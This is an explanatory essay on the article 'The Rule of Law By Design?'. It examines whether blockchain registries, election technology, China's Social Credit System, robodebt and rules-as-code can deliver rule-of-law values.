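# "The Rule of Law 'By Design'?" by Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams: can legal values be built into technology?

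## What does the article ask, and what would a rule of law "by design" be?

*The Rule of Law "By Design"?* (2021), by Monika Zalnieriute, Lyria Bennett Moses and George Williams, examines whether technology can deliver the rule of law, the ideal that law binds the people who hold power as well as the people they govern. It appeared in the *Tulane Law Review* (volume 95, pages 1063 to 1101). The article starts from promises made by others. Enthusiasts have called blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and that is very hard to alter, the "killer app for corruption". Governments have "modernized" elections with claims of more transparency and less fraud. China's Social Credit System, a set of programmes that reward compliance and punish non-compliance, comes with the promise of perfectly predictable, consistent and equal enforcement. The authors call the shared idea a rule of law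 "by design", and they ask whether technologies that embed rule-of-law values actually promote the rule of law.

The journal's website carries the abstract but not the full text, and the abstract raises the question without answering it. The closest available answer in Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams's own words is a doubtful one, in *Automating government decision-making* (2021), a book chapter from the same year. They conclude that good design can help a government honour rule-of-law values but cannot ensure that it does. They write that turning those values into specifications an engineer could follow is a "formidable technical and legal challenge".

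Some references wrongly credit the Tulane article to Zalnieriute alone. The journal lists all three authors, and so does AustLII, a free legal database where the working version is number 31 in the *2021 University of New South Wales Faculty of Law Research Series* (2021). All three worked at UNSW Sydney. Bennett Moses directed its Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, Zalnieriute led the hub's research on AI and law, and Williams was a professor of law and a deputy vice-chancellor.

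### What the rule of law requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, a government should act within a framework of law in everything it does, and should be held accountable through law when someone suggests that it has overstepped. The law should also be the same for everyone, and everyone should have access to its protection. Theorists disagree about how much more the ideal includes, and the answer determines how much a designer would have to build into technology.

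Formal conceptions of the rule of law concern only the form of the law. Rules should be general, public, clear and stable, and should apply to future conduct, so that people can work out in advance what the law requires of them. A brutal curfew would meet this standard if the government announced it beforehand and enforced it without exception. Procedural conceptions add requirements about how officials apply the rules to a particular person: notice of the accusation, a hearing, a chance to present evidence, and a judge who is independent of the accuser. Someone accused of breaking the curfew would then have a right to contest the charge, though the curfew itself could remain in force.

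Substantive conceptions would condemn the curfew too, because they also look at what the law contains. JUSTICE (2019), a British law reform organisation, quotes a well-known substantive definition that the UN Secretary-General gave in 2004. It calls for public laws, equal enforcement and independent adjudication, but it also goes beyond form and procedure by requiring that the laws be "consistent with international human rights norms and standards".

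Lawyers contrast all of these with rule by law, in which a government uses law as a tool without submitting to it. Gori argues in *Rule of Law* that the difference is checks and balances, through which state institutions restrain each other and prevent the arbitrary use of public power. A country under rule by law may have clear rules that its police apply consistently, but no one there can stop the ruler. Software that enforces a government's rules on citizens more reliably therefore extends the government's reach, but it may not restrain the government.

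### The three authors' yardstick

Before the Tulane article, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams published *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision‐Making* (*Modern Law Review*, 2019), which studied two ways of automating official decisions. In one, people write the rules and a computer applies them. In the other, software derives its own rules from records of past cases, usually by machine learning, and uses them to make predictions. The 2021 chapter in de Souza and Spohr's *Technology, Innovation and Access to Justice* examines the same two methods and sets out the values it uses to assess them.

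Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams limit the rule of law to its formal and procedural side. They set aside rights such as free speech and privacy, arguing that this narrower core is the most widely accepted across political systems. Its three components are transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law.

**Transparency and accountability.** Judges in some American states consult COMPAS, a program that estimates from past data how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use the scores as long as they did not leave the decision to the software. The court added that the defendant could check public records for accuracy and supply other data himself. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams object that checking the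 facts that go into a score is different from challenging how the program calculates it. Publishing the method would address only the first of three sources of opacity they take from the researcher Jenna Burrell: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of some machine learning, which even experts cannot understand.

**Predictability and consistency.** The example is "robodebt", an Australian scheme announced in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare. The tax office recorded income by year and the welfare agency by fortnight. When the figures did not match, the agency wrote to the person concerned, and if they did not reply through its online portal, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year. A casual worker might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and claim benefits from January. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000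 for every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing, and the system uses that figure to calculate a debt. The letters did not explain that variation in income over the year affected the result. About 20 per cent of the people who received debt notices later showed that they owed nothing.

Robodebt was consistent in that it performed the same calculation for everyone, but the formula in its software did not match the rule in the statute. An official's misreading of a statute leads to errors in some cases, while a misreading written into code is repeated in every case to which the formula applies.

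**Equality before the law.** A computer gives the same answer to the same inputs and cannot be bribed, which the authors count as a real gain. But the inputs can reflect existing inequality. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often the police have stopped a defendant and when they first did so. Given the history of racial profiling by American police, Black defendants are likely to report more stops and a younger age at the first one. Race can therefore affect the score even if it isn't entered as a variable.

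Of the four systems that Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams examine, only the one used by Sweden's student finance agency meets their standard. Its software applies public rules, and the law requires an officer to sign each decision and take responsibility for it. Students can appeal to a separate board. But the sign-off is only as good a safeguard as the officer makes it. The authors point out that if officials may cite the computer's output as their reason, accountability "remains flawed despite assurances".

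The authors chose the four cases for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often automation goes wrong. The article's test of the rule of law is relatively easy for machines to pass, though, because computers are best at repeating a rule exactly. A substantive test would have been harder for all four systems.

### From "code is law" to "by design"

The idea behind "by design" owes most to the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that software regulates people much as buildings do. A wall keeps people out of a room whether or not they respect the rule against entering, and a login page does the same online. The book's second edition, quoted in Ződi and Bódig's *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), describes hardware and software together as "a set of constraints on how you can behave". Lessig's slogan "code is law" was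 largely a warning that programmers were making rules for the public, who had little say in them.

Ordinary law works mostly through people's decisions. A driver reads the speed limit, may ignore it, and risks a fine. Code can remove that decision. Ződi and Bódig cite the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword's example of satellite-controlled golf carts that cannot leave their path, so golfers neither break nor obey the rule about driving on the grass. Brownsword distinguishes this "technological management" from two other ways in which technology meets law, which are helping officials apply rules and automating their decisions. Robodebt and the Swedish system are examples of automated decisions. An official could in principle have overridden either system, but a golfer cannot override the cart.

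Pursuing a legal aim "by design" means applying Lessig's observation deliberately. If code will constrain people anyway, its makers can choose constraints that serve the law. The most familiar case is privacy by design, which builds data protection into systems from the start, and "The Rule of Law 'By Design'?" says that the general idea is not new. Lawmakers have also begun to adapt law to technology. *The Rule of Tech?* (2025) describes experiments in several jurisdictions with "digital-ready" legislation, drafted so that computers can carry it out smoothly.

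The phrase "rule of law by design" has since acquired a second use. Bisoyi (2024), in *Blockchain and Legitimacy*, a Munich doctoral dissertation that Springer published as a book in 2025, treats the rule of law as a standard that blockchain systems must themselves meet. Their designers should leave room for due process and for challenges to what the code does. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams ask instead whether technology can supply the rule of law to a society. A system could meet Bisoyi's standard and still do little towards that larger aim. Bisoyi is cautious even about the more limited aim, arguing that designers can build in a specific legal feature, but that the rule of law has so many social and legal dimensions that automating it "may not be feasible".

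### Three claims inside one phrase

Talk of a rule of law "by design" mixes claims of very different strength. The most modest is that technology can help officials follow the law, which Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams accept. They write in the 2021 chapter that automation can bring government decisions closer to all the values on their list, provided that people design, implement and supervise it properly, and they cite the Swedish agency as evidence.

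A bolder claim is that technology can guarantee lawful conduct. The Tulane article's abstract opens with the question of whether technology can "promote, or even guarantee, the rule of law". The chapter gives good reason to reject the claim. Code can guarantee lawful conduct only if it states the law correctly, and robodebt's code did not. The authors add that some techniques raise "intractable problems" even when people stay closely involved. They argue that a program may be the wrong tool for sentencing, however well built, if nobody can make its reasoning comprehensible to a defendant.

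The article mainly disputes a different claim, that building legal values into a system strengthens the rule of law. Someone could grant that a system is predictable, consistent and even-handed and still deny this. Suppose a city installs cameras that fine every illegally parked car. Enforcement becomes more predictable, and drivers can no longer talk their way out of a ticket. But suppose the mayor can also rewrite the parking rules overnight, and no court will hear a complaint. The drivers then live under a more efficient form of rule by law. The authors give a real example, China's Social Credit System, which they say works as a tool of social control precisely because people can predict the consequences of what they do.

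A defender of the technology can fairly reply that predictable and impartial enforcement is part of the rule of law on any conception, so a gain there is a gain overall, other things being equal. The dispute is then about whether, once the system is running, courts can still examine the rule, officials still feel answerable for it, and the person fined can reach someone with the power to cancel the fine. Judicature's *An Almost Sacred Responsibility* gives a reason to think these matter as much as the rules do. It argues that the rule of law needs an "ethos of fidelity" as well as formal and institutional standards, meaning that members of a community take responsibility for holding one another, and officials above all, to the law. The habit of taking complaints seriously therefore has to come from the people who run the office, even if a designer builds the complaints page.

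### What changed between 2019 and 2021

In their 2019 *Modern Law Review* article, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams asked how automation affects the rule of law. Governments were already buying automated systems, chiefly for speed and savings (robodebt began as a budget measure), and the effect on legal values was a by-product. The article concluded that automation can "both enhance and detract from" those values. "The Rule of Law 'By Design'?", a chapter that grew out of a 2018 conference in Berlin, went further and raised the possibility of writing the rule of law into the technical specifications of government software. It left open whether such values "can be fully integrated".

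In the Tulane article, Zalnieriute and colleagues take up that open question by examining technologies whose promoters offer rule-of-law values as the benefit itself. This is a harder test. A government can at least try to defend a welfare system that harms accountability if the system saves money. But if people adopt a technology to make power more accountable and it does not do so, they have lost their reason for adopting it. The article also covers much more than the individual government decisions of the earlier work, since it includes blockchain and election technology.

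Both the chapter and the Tulane article discuss Social Credit. In 2021 the authors associate it with the promise of predictable, consistent and equal enforcement, which covers two of the three components of their earlier yardstick. It leaves out the third, transparency and accountability, which concerns the conduct of those who do the enforcing.

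## What do blockchain, election technology and China's Social Credit System show?

### Blockchain and the land registry

Land registries have become a popular test of the claim that blockchain is the "killer app for corruption". In many countries, a clerk with access to the files can change the recorded owner of a house. Marks (2018), in *Distributed Ledger Technologies and Corruption*, retells the case of Mariana Catalina Izaguirre, who had lived in her house in the capital of Honduras for three decades and held an official title. The country's Property Institute also listed another owner, who persuaded a judge to evict her in 2009. By the time officials sorted out the confusion, the house was gone. A register that nobody could secretly alter would make ownership more predictable and let the public see what officials do to the records.

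Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, introduced the method:

1. Someone who wants to make a payment announces it to a network of computers, each with its own copy of the ledger. The computers check the payer's digital signature and look in their copies to see whether the payer has the coins.
2. They group accepted payments into a block and put the block through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character produces a completely different number.
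3. Every block includes the hash of the block before it. If someone alters a payment in block 100, that block's hash no longer matches the one written in block 101. Correcting block 101 changes its own hash, which breaks the link to block 102, and so on to the end of the chain.
4. Adding a block takes "proof of work". A computer tries one number after another until it finds one that brings the block's hash down to a target, and the network adjusts the target so that this takes about ten minutes. A forger would have to redo the work for the altered block and every later one while the other computers kept adding more.

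Marks notes that a forger would therefore need more than half of the network's processing power, which would cost any one actor more than it was worth.

This works for Bitcoin because a coin is only an entry in the ledger, so the computers can check everything that matters about it. A house exists outside the ledger, so they can't check whether its deed is genuine. Suppose a clerk takes a bribe and registers a forged deed. The clerk's signature is genuine and the hash matches the forged deed, so the entry passes every check. Anyone who inspects it ten years later can confirm that nobody has changed it since. U4's *Blockchain as an anti-corruption tool*, an introduction from a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, calls the result "a false, immutable record".

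Marks recommends a procedure for reviewing disputes and overwriting wrong entries. This is sensible, but it means trusting an official with the record again. If no official could change the record, judges couldn't either. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, argue that blockchains challenge the rule of law because they operate across borders, run code autonomously and often hide their users behind pseudonyms. If someone stole a house recorded on such a system, a court might have nobody it could order to return it.

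Georgia kept its land registry under state control. Its National Agency of Public Registry started using a blockchain in 2016 with the technology company Bitfury. By 2018 it had published 1.5 million land titles on the blockchain, according to *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, a report from the United Nations initiative U4SSC. The ownership details remain in the agency's central database. Ahma and Al-Saleh explain in *Harnessing Blockchain to Facilitate Digital Transformation* (2021) that the agency writes only hashes to the blockchain. If someone later changes a document in the database, its hash will no longer match the one on the blockchain. This is an improvement on the earlier digital register. U4SSC reports that employees could change records in that register and that it was difficult to hold anyone accountable.

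U4SSC also credits the blockchain with cutting operating costs by 90 per cent and registration time from three days to ten minutes. Both figures are doubtful. Ten minutes is roughly the time needed to put a finished title on the blockchain, and in 2019 the whole registration still took between one and four working days. As for the savings, U4's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022) cites a 2019 study that found no evaluation of the project's cost efficiency. The same study found that nobody had compared blockchain with other solutions before the pilot began.

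U4 gives most of the credit to reforms that started in 2004, after a change of government. Georgia abolished its old registries, set up a self-financing agency and digitised the paper maps. It also replaced bribes for fast service with an official fee paid to the agency. Georgia's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, an international ranking, rose markedly after 2004 and levelled off after 2016, the year the blockchain was introduced. The blockchain therefore cannot have caused the earlier improvement, although the index covers the whole public sector and is too crude to show that the blockchain did nothing.

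Honduras had the corruption but had not made the reforms. In 2014 a local anti-corruption group reported that politicians were trading land titles for votes and selling desirable plots for bribes. Registration normally took ten months, but one official cleared a title in two hours for a bribe. Much of this had little to do with altered records, and even a perfect ledger would accurately record a minister's grant of a plot to a crony. The Texan start-up Factom nevertheless proposed moving the registry to a blockchain, and in May 2015 Reuters reported that the government had agreed. According to Marks, no agreement existed, and neither side corrected the story for months. The story gave Factom a client to show its investors and made the government appear to be reforming.

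Marks still thinks blockchain registries can work where a government wants them to, and he points to a promising pilot in Ghana. U4 reports that a blockchain project there produced little beyond a memorandum signed in 2018, though he and U4 may be describing different schemes. Transparency International UK (2017) welcomed the technology but warned that in a true kleptocracy an audit trail "still needs an independent judiciary to uphold it".

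Georgia is still experimenting. In December 2025 its Ministry of Justice signed a memorandum with the blockchain platform Hedera to explore a "possible migration" of the registry's data (Rahimova, *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use in public registry*, 2025). A working group is now studying how to move the data, according to the National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025). At a World Bank conference in May 2026, the deputy justice minister presented the agency's research on turning property into digital tokens.

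The legislature still decides the harder question of who owns what. Parliament of Georgia's *The Legal Affairs Committee approved the legal amendments* (2025) describes a draft law under which the agency would recognise ownership of illegally occupied plots until January 2027. Officials will have to decide which occupiers qualify before their ownership can be recorded on a blockchain.

### Voting machines and voting apps

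Governments that "modernize" elections have to publish an accurate total while hiding every individual vote, whereas a land registry can publish who owns each plot. If a voter can prove how she voted, an employer can demand the proof and a vote-buyer can pay for it, but without proof she will struggle to show that someone changed her vote. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) lists vote-selling and coercion after the vote as the first group of threats specific to electronic voting.

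Paper ballots work fairly well for keeping votes secret while letting observers check the count. The voter marks the paper alone and puts it in a box, where it mixes with the others, and observers from rival parties watch the box and the count. When software counts the votes, observers cannot watch it do so.

Cryptographers have tried to make electronic elections checkable. In Helios, one of the first academic systems, the voter's device encrypts her ballot and gives her a receipt for the encrypted version. She can use the receipt to check that her encrypted ballot appears on a public list, but it doesn't reveal her choice to anyone else. The election's organisers then publish a mathematical proof that the total matches the encrypted ballots.

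There is a serious argument for keeping the public list on a blockchain. Homoliak and Švondr (2025), in *VoteMate*, consider a government that starts to manipulate the central voting system it runs. If many independent computers held copies of the list, the government could not delete ballots unnoticed. This is closer to the purpose of the rule of law than anything in the Georgian registry, because it would restrain the people with the most power and the most to gain from cheating.

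A blockchain protects a ballot only after the ballot has been added to it. In 2018 West Virginia became the first American state to let selected voters, mainly people overseas, vote in a federal election on their phones, using an app called Voatz. The company said that a blockchain, biometric checks and secure storage on the phone protected the votes. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, reverse-engineered the Android version for the first public security analysis of the app, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They found that an attacker who gained full control of a voter's phone could switch off the app's defences, see how she had voted, steal her PIN and change her vote without her noticing, and that the blockchain would then preserve the changed vote.

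The researchers built their own model of the company's server instead of testing the live one. Route Fifty's *Online voting takes another hit* (2020) reports that they blamed the company's "minimal available documentation". Their study shows what an attacker could do, not that anyone stole a vote. The trial "ended without disaster", according to *Blockchain-Based Secure Online Voting Platform Ensuring Voter Anonymity, Integrity, and End-to-End Verifiability* (2025), but that is weak reassurance because an undetected attack would have left the same impression.

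Voatz claimed that people had cast more than 80,000 votes with its mobile voting app in over 50 elections between 2016 and early 2020. The security company Trail of Bits wrote in its review, *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), that four earlier assessments had failed to settle the public's doubts. Specter and colleagues write that West Virginia and a county in Washington state dropped the app for the 2020 primaries because of the MIT study.

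In Germany the objection to voting machines was constitutional. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used them, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The interior ministry already had to approve the machines, but in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* the Federal Constitutional Court held that this approval was not enough. It reasoned that elections are public, so all their essential steps must be open to public examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. When machines are used, citizens must be able to check both the voting and the count reliably and "without special expert knowledge".

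Publishing a machine's source code would not meet that last condition, because most voters cannot read code. A voter who cannot follow a cryptographic proof has to trust an expert who can, much as German voters had to trust the ministry. On the day of the ruling, KIT's *Bingo Voting Increases Security of Voting Machines* (2009), a press release from a research institute in Karlsruhe, pointed out that the court still allowed machines whose count people can check, and presented the institute's own system as one. A machine that also prints a paper ballot would meet the condition more easily, since anyone can count paper ballots.

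Paper ballots also require trust, because few voters stay to watch the count, but any voter could watch it and understand what they saw. The better argument for online voting is that some people can't easily reach a polling station. A soldier abroad may otherwise have to use a postal ballot that arrives late. A state might reasonably accept some risk to include her, but it would be harder to justify imposing the same risk on everyone.

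Designers now want the blockchain to do less. *Blockchain-Based Secure Online Voting Platform* concludes from earlier trials that using it only to lock in the final tally prevents tampering without exposing ballots. That would stop someone from changing the result after the count, but it would not have protected a vote cast in West Virginia on a compromised phone.

### The Social Credit System

Promoters of blockchain registries and online elections offer the technology as a check on the people who run public institutions. China's Social Credit System mostly monitors the people and companies that those institutions govern. Such systems, which Zalnieriute and colleagues call "panoptic" because they let an authority watch everyone, offer the benefit of uniform enforcement.

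China's central government declared the Social Credit System a national task in 2014. Von Blomberg (2019), in *The Social Credit System and China's Rule of Law*, describes how it is supposed to work. Authorities collect and exchange data about "credit subjects", public and private bodies use it in their decisions, and naming and shaming becomes a prominent punishment. Suppose an inspector in one province catches a food company falsifying its safety records. Ordinarily the company might pay a fine and carry on elsewhere. With a shared record, officials in the next province could refuse it a licence, a bank could refuse it a loan, and customers could find its name on a public blacklist.

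In practice there has been no single system of this kind, and China has not given its citizens a national score. Von Blomberg found selected local governments and companies experimenting with their own schemes for scoring citizens, businesses or the administration itself. When each city decides what to count and how heavily, the same conduct can have different consequences in different cities. Many Western reports missed this and described a finished Orwellian system. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, calls this coverage hyperbolic in places. Both the official promise of uniform enforcement and the foreign fear of total surveillance assume that China's bureaucracies were more integrated than they were.

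The government is still pursuing integration. On 31 March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Opinions on improving the system. Backer (2025) describes them as perhaps the first major theoretical development since 2014, and one that may surprise observers who thought the project was becoming narrower and more technical. Because the Opinions are a policy directive, the party and the executive can set the direction of a system for enforcing the law without a legislature's approval.

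If the integration succeeded, every agency in China would apply the same blacklist in the same way. That list might include people who "disturb public order". If officials used this phrase for anyone who petitions against them, every petitioner would lose the right to buy a train ticket, and nobody could bribe their way off the list. Enforcement would be equal and predictable, and the officials who wrote the rule would be safer from complaint than before. This would be rule by law, and greater consistency would make it worse, because some petitioners could still have travelled under sloppy enforcement.

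Another Chinese system may have moved even further from the rule of law. University of Cologne's *Rule by algorithm when code displaces law* (2026) summarises an article on whether law is losing its place as the state's main instrument for governing the population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, software gave each person a coloured health code that determined whether they could take public transport, enter a hospital or move between neighbourhoods. According to the article, the codes operated independently of legal rules and courts. A government that rules by law at least has to state rules that people can read and try to follow, whereas someone whose code turned red might not have known what they had done to cause it.

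The Social Credit System is easier to defend than its foreign critics usually allow. Local officials in China have long enforced the law unevenly, protecting well-connected firms and pursuing others. A shared record makes this favouritism harder to hide. One of the best-known blacklists names people who have failed to obey court judgments and restricts their travel by air and high-speed rail. This gives creditors who win in court a better chance of being paid. If some schemes also score the administration, the system may put pressure on officials as well as citizens.

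This defence depends on local officials, who still decide whether to record an offence. If an official overlooks an offence at his cousin's factory, the shared record won't show it. If he fines a rival business out of spite, other agencies may trust his entry and add penalties of their own, so the rival may lose its licence and credit as well as the fine. A shared record therefore reduces arbitrary enforcement only if someone can challenge the original entry and get every resulting penalty cancelled. Local scoring schemes add another kind of discretion, since the officials who once bent the rules for particular people can write the scoring rules.

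Scoring the administration doesn't fill the gap either. It helps higher levels of government discipline lower ones, which people with a corrupt mayor may welcome. But the central authorities, who direct the system, are not accountable under it.

### Where the cases meet and part

In all three cases, the technology protects a step that comes after the decision most open to abuse. By then, someone has already registered a deed, chosen a candidate on a phone or recorded an offence. The software passes that decision on more reliably than paper would, whether or not it was honest.

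Mistakes are much harder to correct in some of these systems than in others. If a Georgian court finds that a deed was forged, it can order a new entry, and the blockchain will help show when the false one appeared. Altered votes are much harder to correct because ballot secrecy deliberately removes the link between voter and vote. A court may be unable to tell which ballots to correct and may have to order a new election. Officials can take a name off a Chinese blacklist at any time, but the person listed may have to rely on the same government that put it there to remove it.

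The cases also differ in the institutions around the technology. Georgia had rebuilt its registry before it added the blockchain. In West Virginia, independent researchers could publish the voting app's flaws, and the state stopped using it within weeks. German citizens challenged their government's use of voting machines in a constitutional court and won. In Honduras, a blockchain project was announced after a public scandal over land titles, but the titles did not change.

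## Can legal values be written into code at all?

In an approach called rules as code, governments write legislation, or an official version of it, in a form that computers can execute. This goes further than blockchain registries and voting apps, which leave legislation unchanged. Several governments have run pilot studies. If an agency's software contained the statute, a clerk could not easily depart from it.

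Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, accepts that this has some appeal. Many legal rules have an if-then structure that suits a program, and an official who wanted to favour a friend would have to override the software and perhaps give a reason. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, lists failings such as prejudice, cowardice and tiredness that lead officials to depart from the law and that machines might avoid. He judges machines by a formal conception of the rule of law because it gives AI its "best shot", but he doubts that they can deliver even this much consistency.

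### Turning a statute into code

Belgian law lets migrants in the country apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Smuha explains that the legislature chose a broad term so that officials could respond to situations nobody had foreseen. A programmer automating the rule would have to decide in advance which circumstances count and what data would prove them. If the list included war and serious illness but not a sudden border closure, the program would reject an application from someone stranded by a closure, even though most officials would probably consider that circumstance exceptional.

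Officials can replace judgment with numbers even without software. Smuha describes a case before the EU's Court of Justice about a person seeking protection from indiscriminate violence. The authority had refused protection after looking only at the ratio of casualties to the area's population. The court warned that such a test could reduce the protection people need.

Software that derives its rules from data doesn't need a list, but it can arrive at rules that no legislature would pass. Idaho used a statistical system to set care budgets for disabled adults. After people whose budgets had fallen brought a class action, it emerged that some needs lowered a budget when they should have raised it. Needing help with eating lowered it by $5,715, and an additional neurological impairment lowered it by $8,095. Smuha deliberately chose cases that show the danger, so they are weak evidence of how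 common such errors are.

Smuha argues that programmers who tried to code more readings of the law would have to foresee every future case. It seems better to leave the law's open-ended words uncoded. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes the legislative drafter Matthew Waddington, for whom Rules as Code means "applying human intelligence, rather than AI". On this view, computers help people work with legislation but don't decide cases.

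Diver arranges the uses of rules as code by how much they could change the law:

1. Drafters add labels to legal texts so that people can search them more easily.
2. Policymakers use code to test a draft, for example to find two sections that contradict each other.
3. Companies build an official coded version into their own systems to comply with the law.
4. An agency runs its own coded version when it delivers services.
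5. The legislature enacts code as the law, and computers enforce it automatically.

The translation argument is strongest against laws enacted as code. It is a weak objection to drafters using software to find contradictions, because people still interpret the finished text.

Newer software also weakens the argument. A large language model can read a person's explanation of why a rule doesn't fit their situation and respond to it. Smuha writes that people cannot challenge an algorithmic system this way, which is true of a fixed list of rules. The American law professor Eugene Volokh, whose view Tasioulas discusses, has the motto "consider the output, not the method". He would in principle let AI replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judgments do.

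If a machine passed Volokh's test, it would be hard to argue that software can't apply a word like "reasonable". But a persuasive interpretation can still be wrong, so the losing party needs somewhere to challenge it.

### Room to object

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt traces this need to the printing press. A ruler who gives an order in person can explain what it means. Printed law reaches readers who never meet its authors and may understand it differently, so legal systems had to allow argument about its meaning and needed courts to settle it. *Conclusions*, from Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL research project on computational law, adds that printing made the rule of law possible but did not cause it. If people cannot contest a norm in court, the study classes it as "discipline, management or administration" rather than law.

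Code can take effect before anyone has interpreted it. Suppose a statute allows an agency to deny benefits to people who refuse to cooperate. The statute doesn't affect a particular person until an official decides that they have refused. Indiana, which began a plan to automate its welfare eligibility checks in 2006, used rules that treated any departure from the application procedure as a refusal. According to Smuha, even missing a caseworker's phone call could count as one, and caseworkers could not easily correct the result. Applicants could still object, but might have to go without food stamps in the meantime.

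A defender of code can reply that the rest of the legal system still applies. Ződi and Bódig argue that code is one of several ways to control behaviour and is not about to replace law. Higher-level law binds the people who make rules in a modern state, so a citizen who can't argue with a machine may still be able to challenge the regulation behind it. A locked gate also enforces a rule immediately, but a neighbour with a right of way can sue to have it opened. The speed of enforcement is also partly a choice, since a legislature could provide that no debt calculated by software takes effect until the person has had a month to object.

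This reply depends on courts being able to review what the software did. Kennedy (2024), in *Rules as code and the rule of law*, uses the Australian case of *Pintarich* to argue that ordinary judicial review is inadequate for this. The tax office had sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the office later demanded interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Kennedy proposes letting judges look beyond the individual dispute and examine how an agency designed and developed its software.

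### Who makes the rule

Somebody has to decide what "exceptional" means before a program can apply it. Smuha asks who makes that choice and who checks that it complies with the law. If a contractor makes it, a private firm has in effect decided what the statute means. Kennedy lists this blurring of the separation of powers among the main risks of rules as code. Another is ossification, in which an old interpretation tends to become harder to change because it is already in the software.

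Officials have always filled gaps in statutes, though, and they can make rigid rules without software. Smuha describes how officials at the Dutch tax authority chose an "all or nothing" reading of a law on childcare allowances. Parents who could not prove part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Published code would at least let outsiders see such a choice and test its effects before it reached thousands of families.

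Kennedy's remedies for the development stage include greater transparency and "literate pair programming", in which a lawyer and a programmer write the code together and explain it as they go. Both would make the choices easier to find, but neither would allow an official to depart from the code in a hard case, as a sensible official might depart from a manual.

Parliament could settle the question of authority by enacting the code itself, but then there would be no separate text to show that the software was wrong. A programming error would have the force of law until parliament corrected it, and many of the members who voted for the code would have been unable to read it. Hundreds of thousands of Australians later depended on a statute being separate from the program that was meant to apply it.

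### Robodebt

Robodebt's software worked as designed when it spread people's annual income evenly over the year, but this could create debts they didn't owe. In an invented example, Priya earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 16, when she earns nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits and calculates that she was overpaid.

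Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. An income of A$1,000 is A$800 over the limit, so it would reduce the benefit by A$400.

| For each of the 16 fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income used | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
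| **Total over 16 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$6,400** |

Priya owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$6,400. The average would give the right answer only if she had earned about the same amount all year. Students often don't, partly because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford adds that governments since 1980 had changed social security law more than 20 times to encourage part-time and casual work. The scheme therefore penalised people for the irregular earnings that earlier policy had encouraged.

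The software would have treated everyone with Priya's figures the same way, but using it broke the requirement of legality, which is that officials act within the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry's final report, records the finding that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

It also denied people a fair chance to answer. Before robodebt, officials had used averaging "relatively seldom", according to the inquiry's report as quoted by LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. An agency that wants to recover a past payment should have grounds for believing the person was not entitled to it in the fortnight it covered, and an annual figure cannot provide those grounds. Robodebt instead left recipients to prove they owed nothing. Priya would have had to find old payslips to disprove a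 debt the agency had never established.

Robodebt is weaker evidence for the translation argument than it first appears, because the statute did not depend here on a vague word like "reasonable". A competent programmer could have coded a test based on each fortnight's income, but the agency lacked the fortnightly figures and used an annual one instead. The fault lay in that choice and in how hard it was for anyone outside the agency to reverse it.

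People could appeal to a tribunal, but a chapter in *Automated States* (2023), part of a book edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, reports that external tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts and that this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it". A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the formula went on producing others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency bring tribunal cases with significant legal issues to senior officials' attention and that important first-instance decisions be published.

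Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

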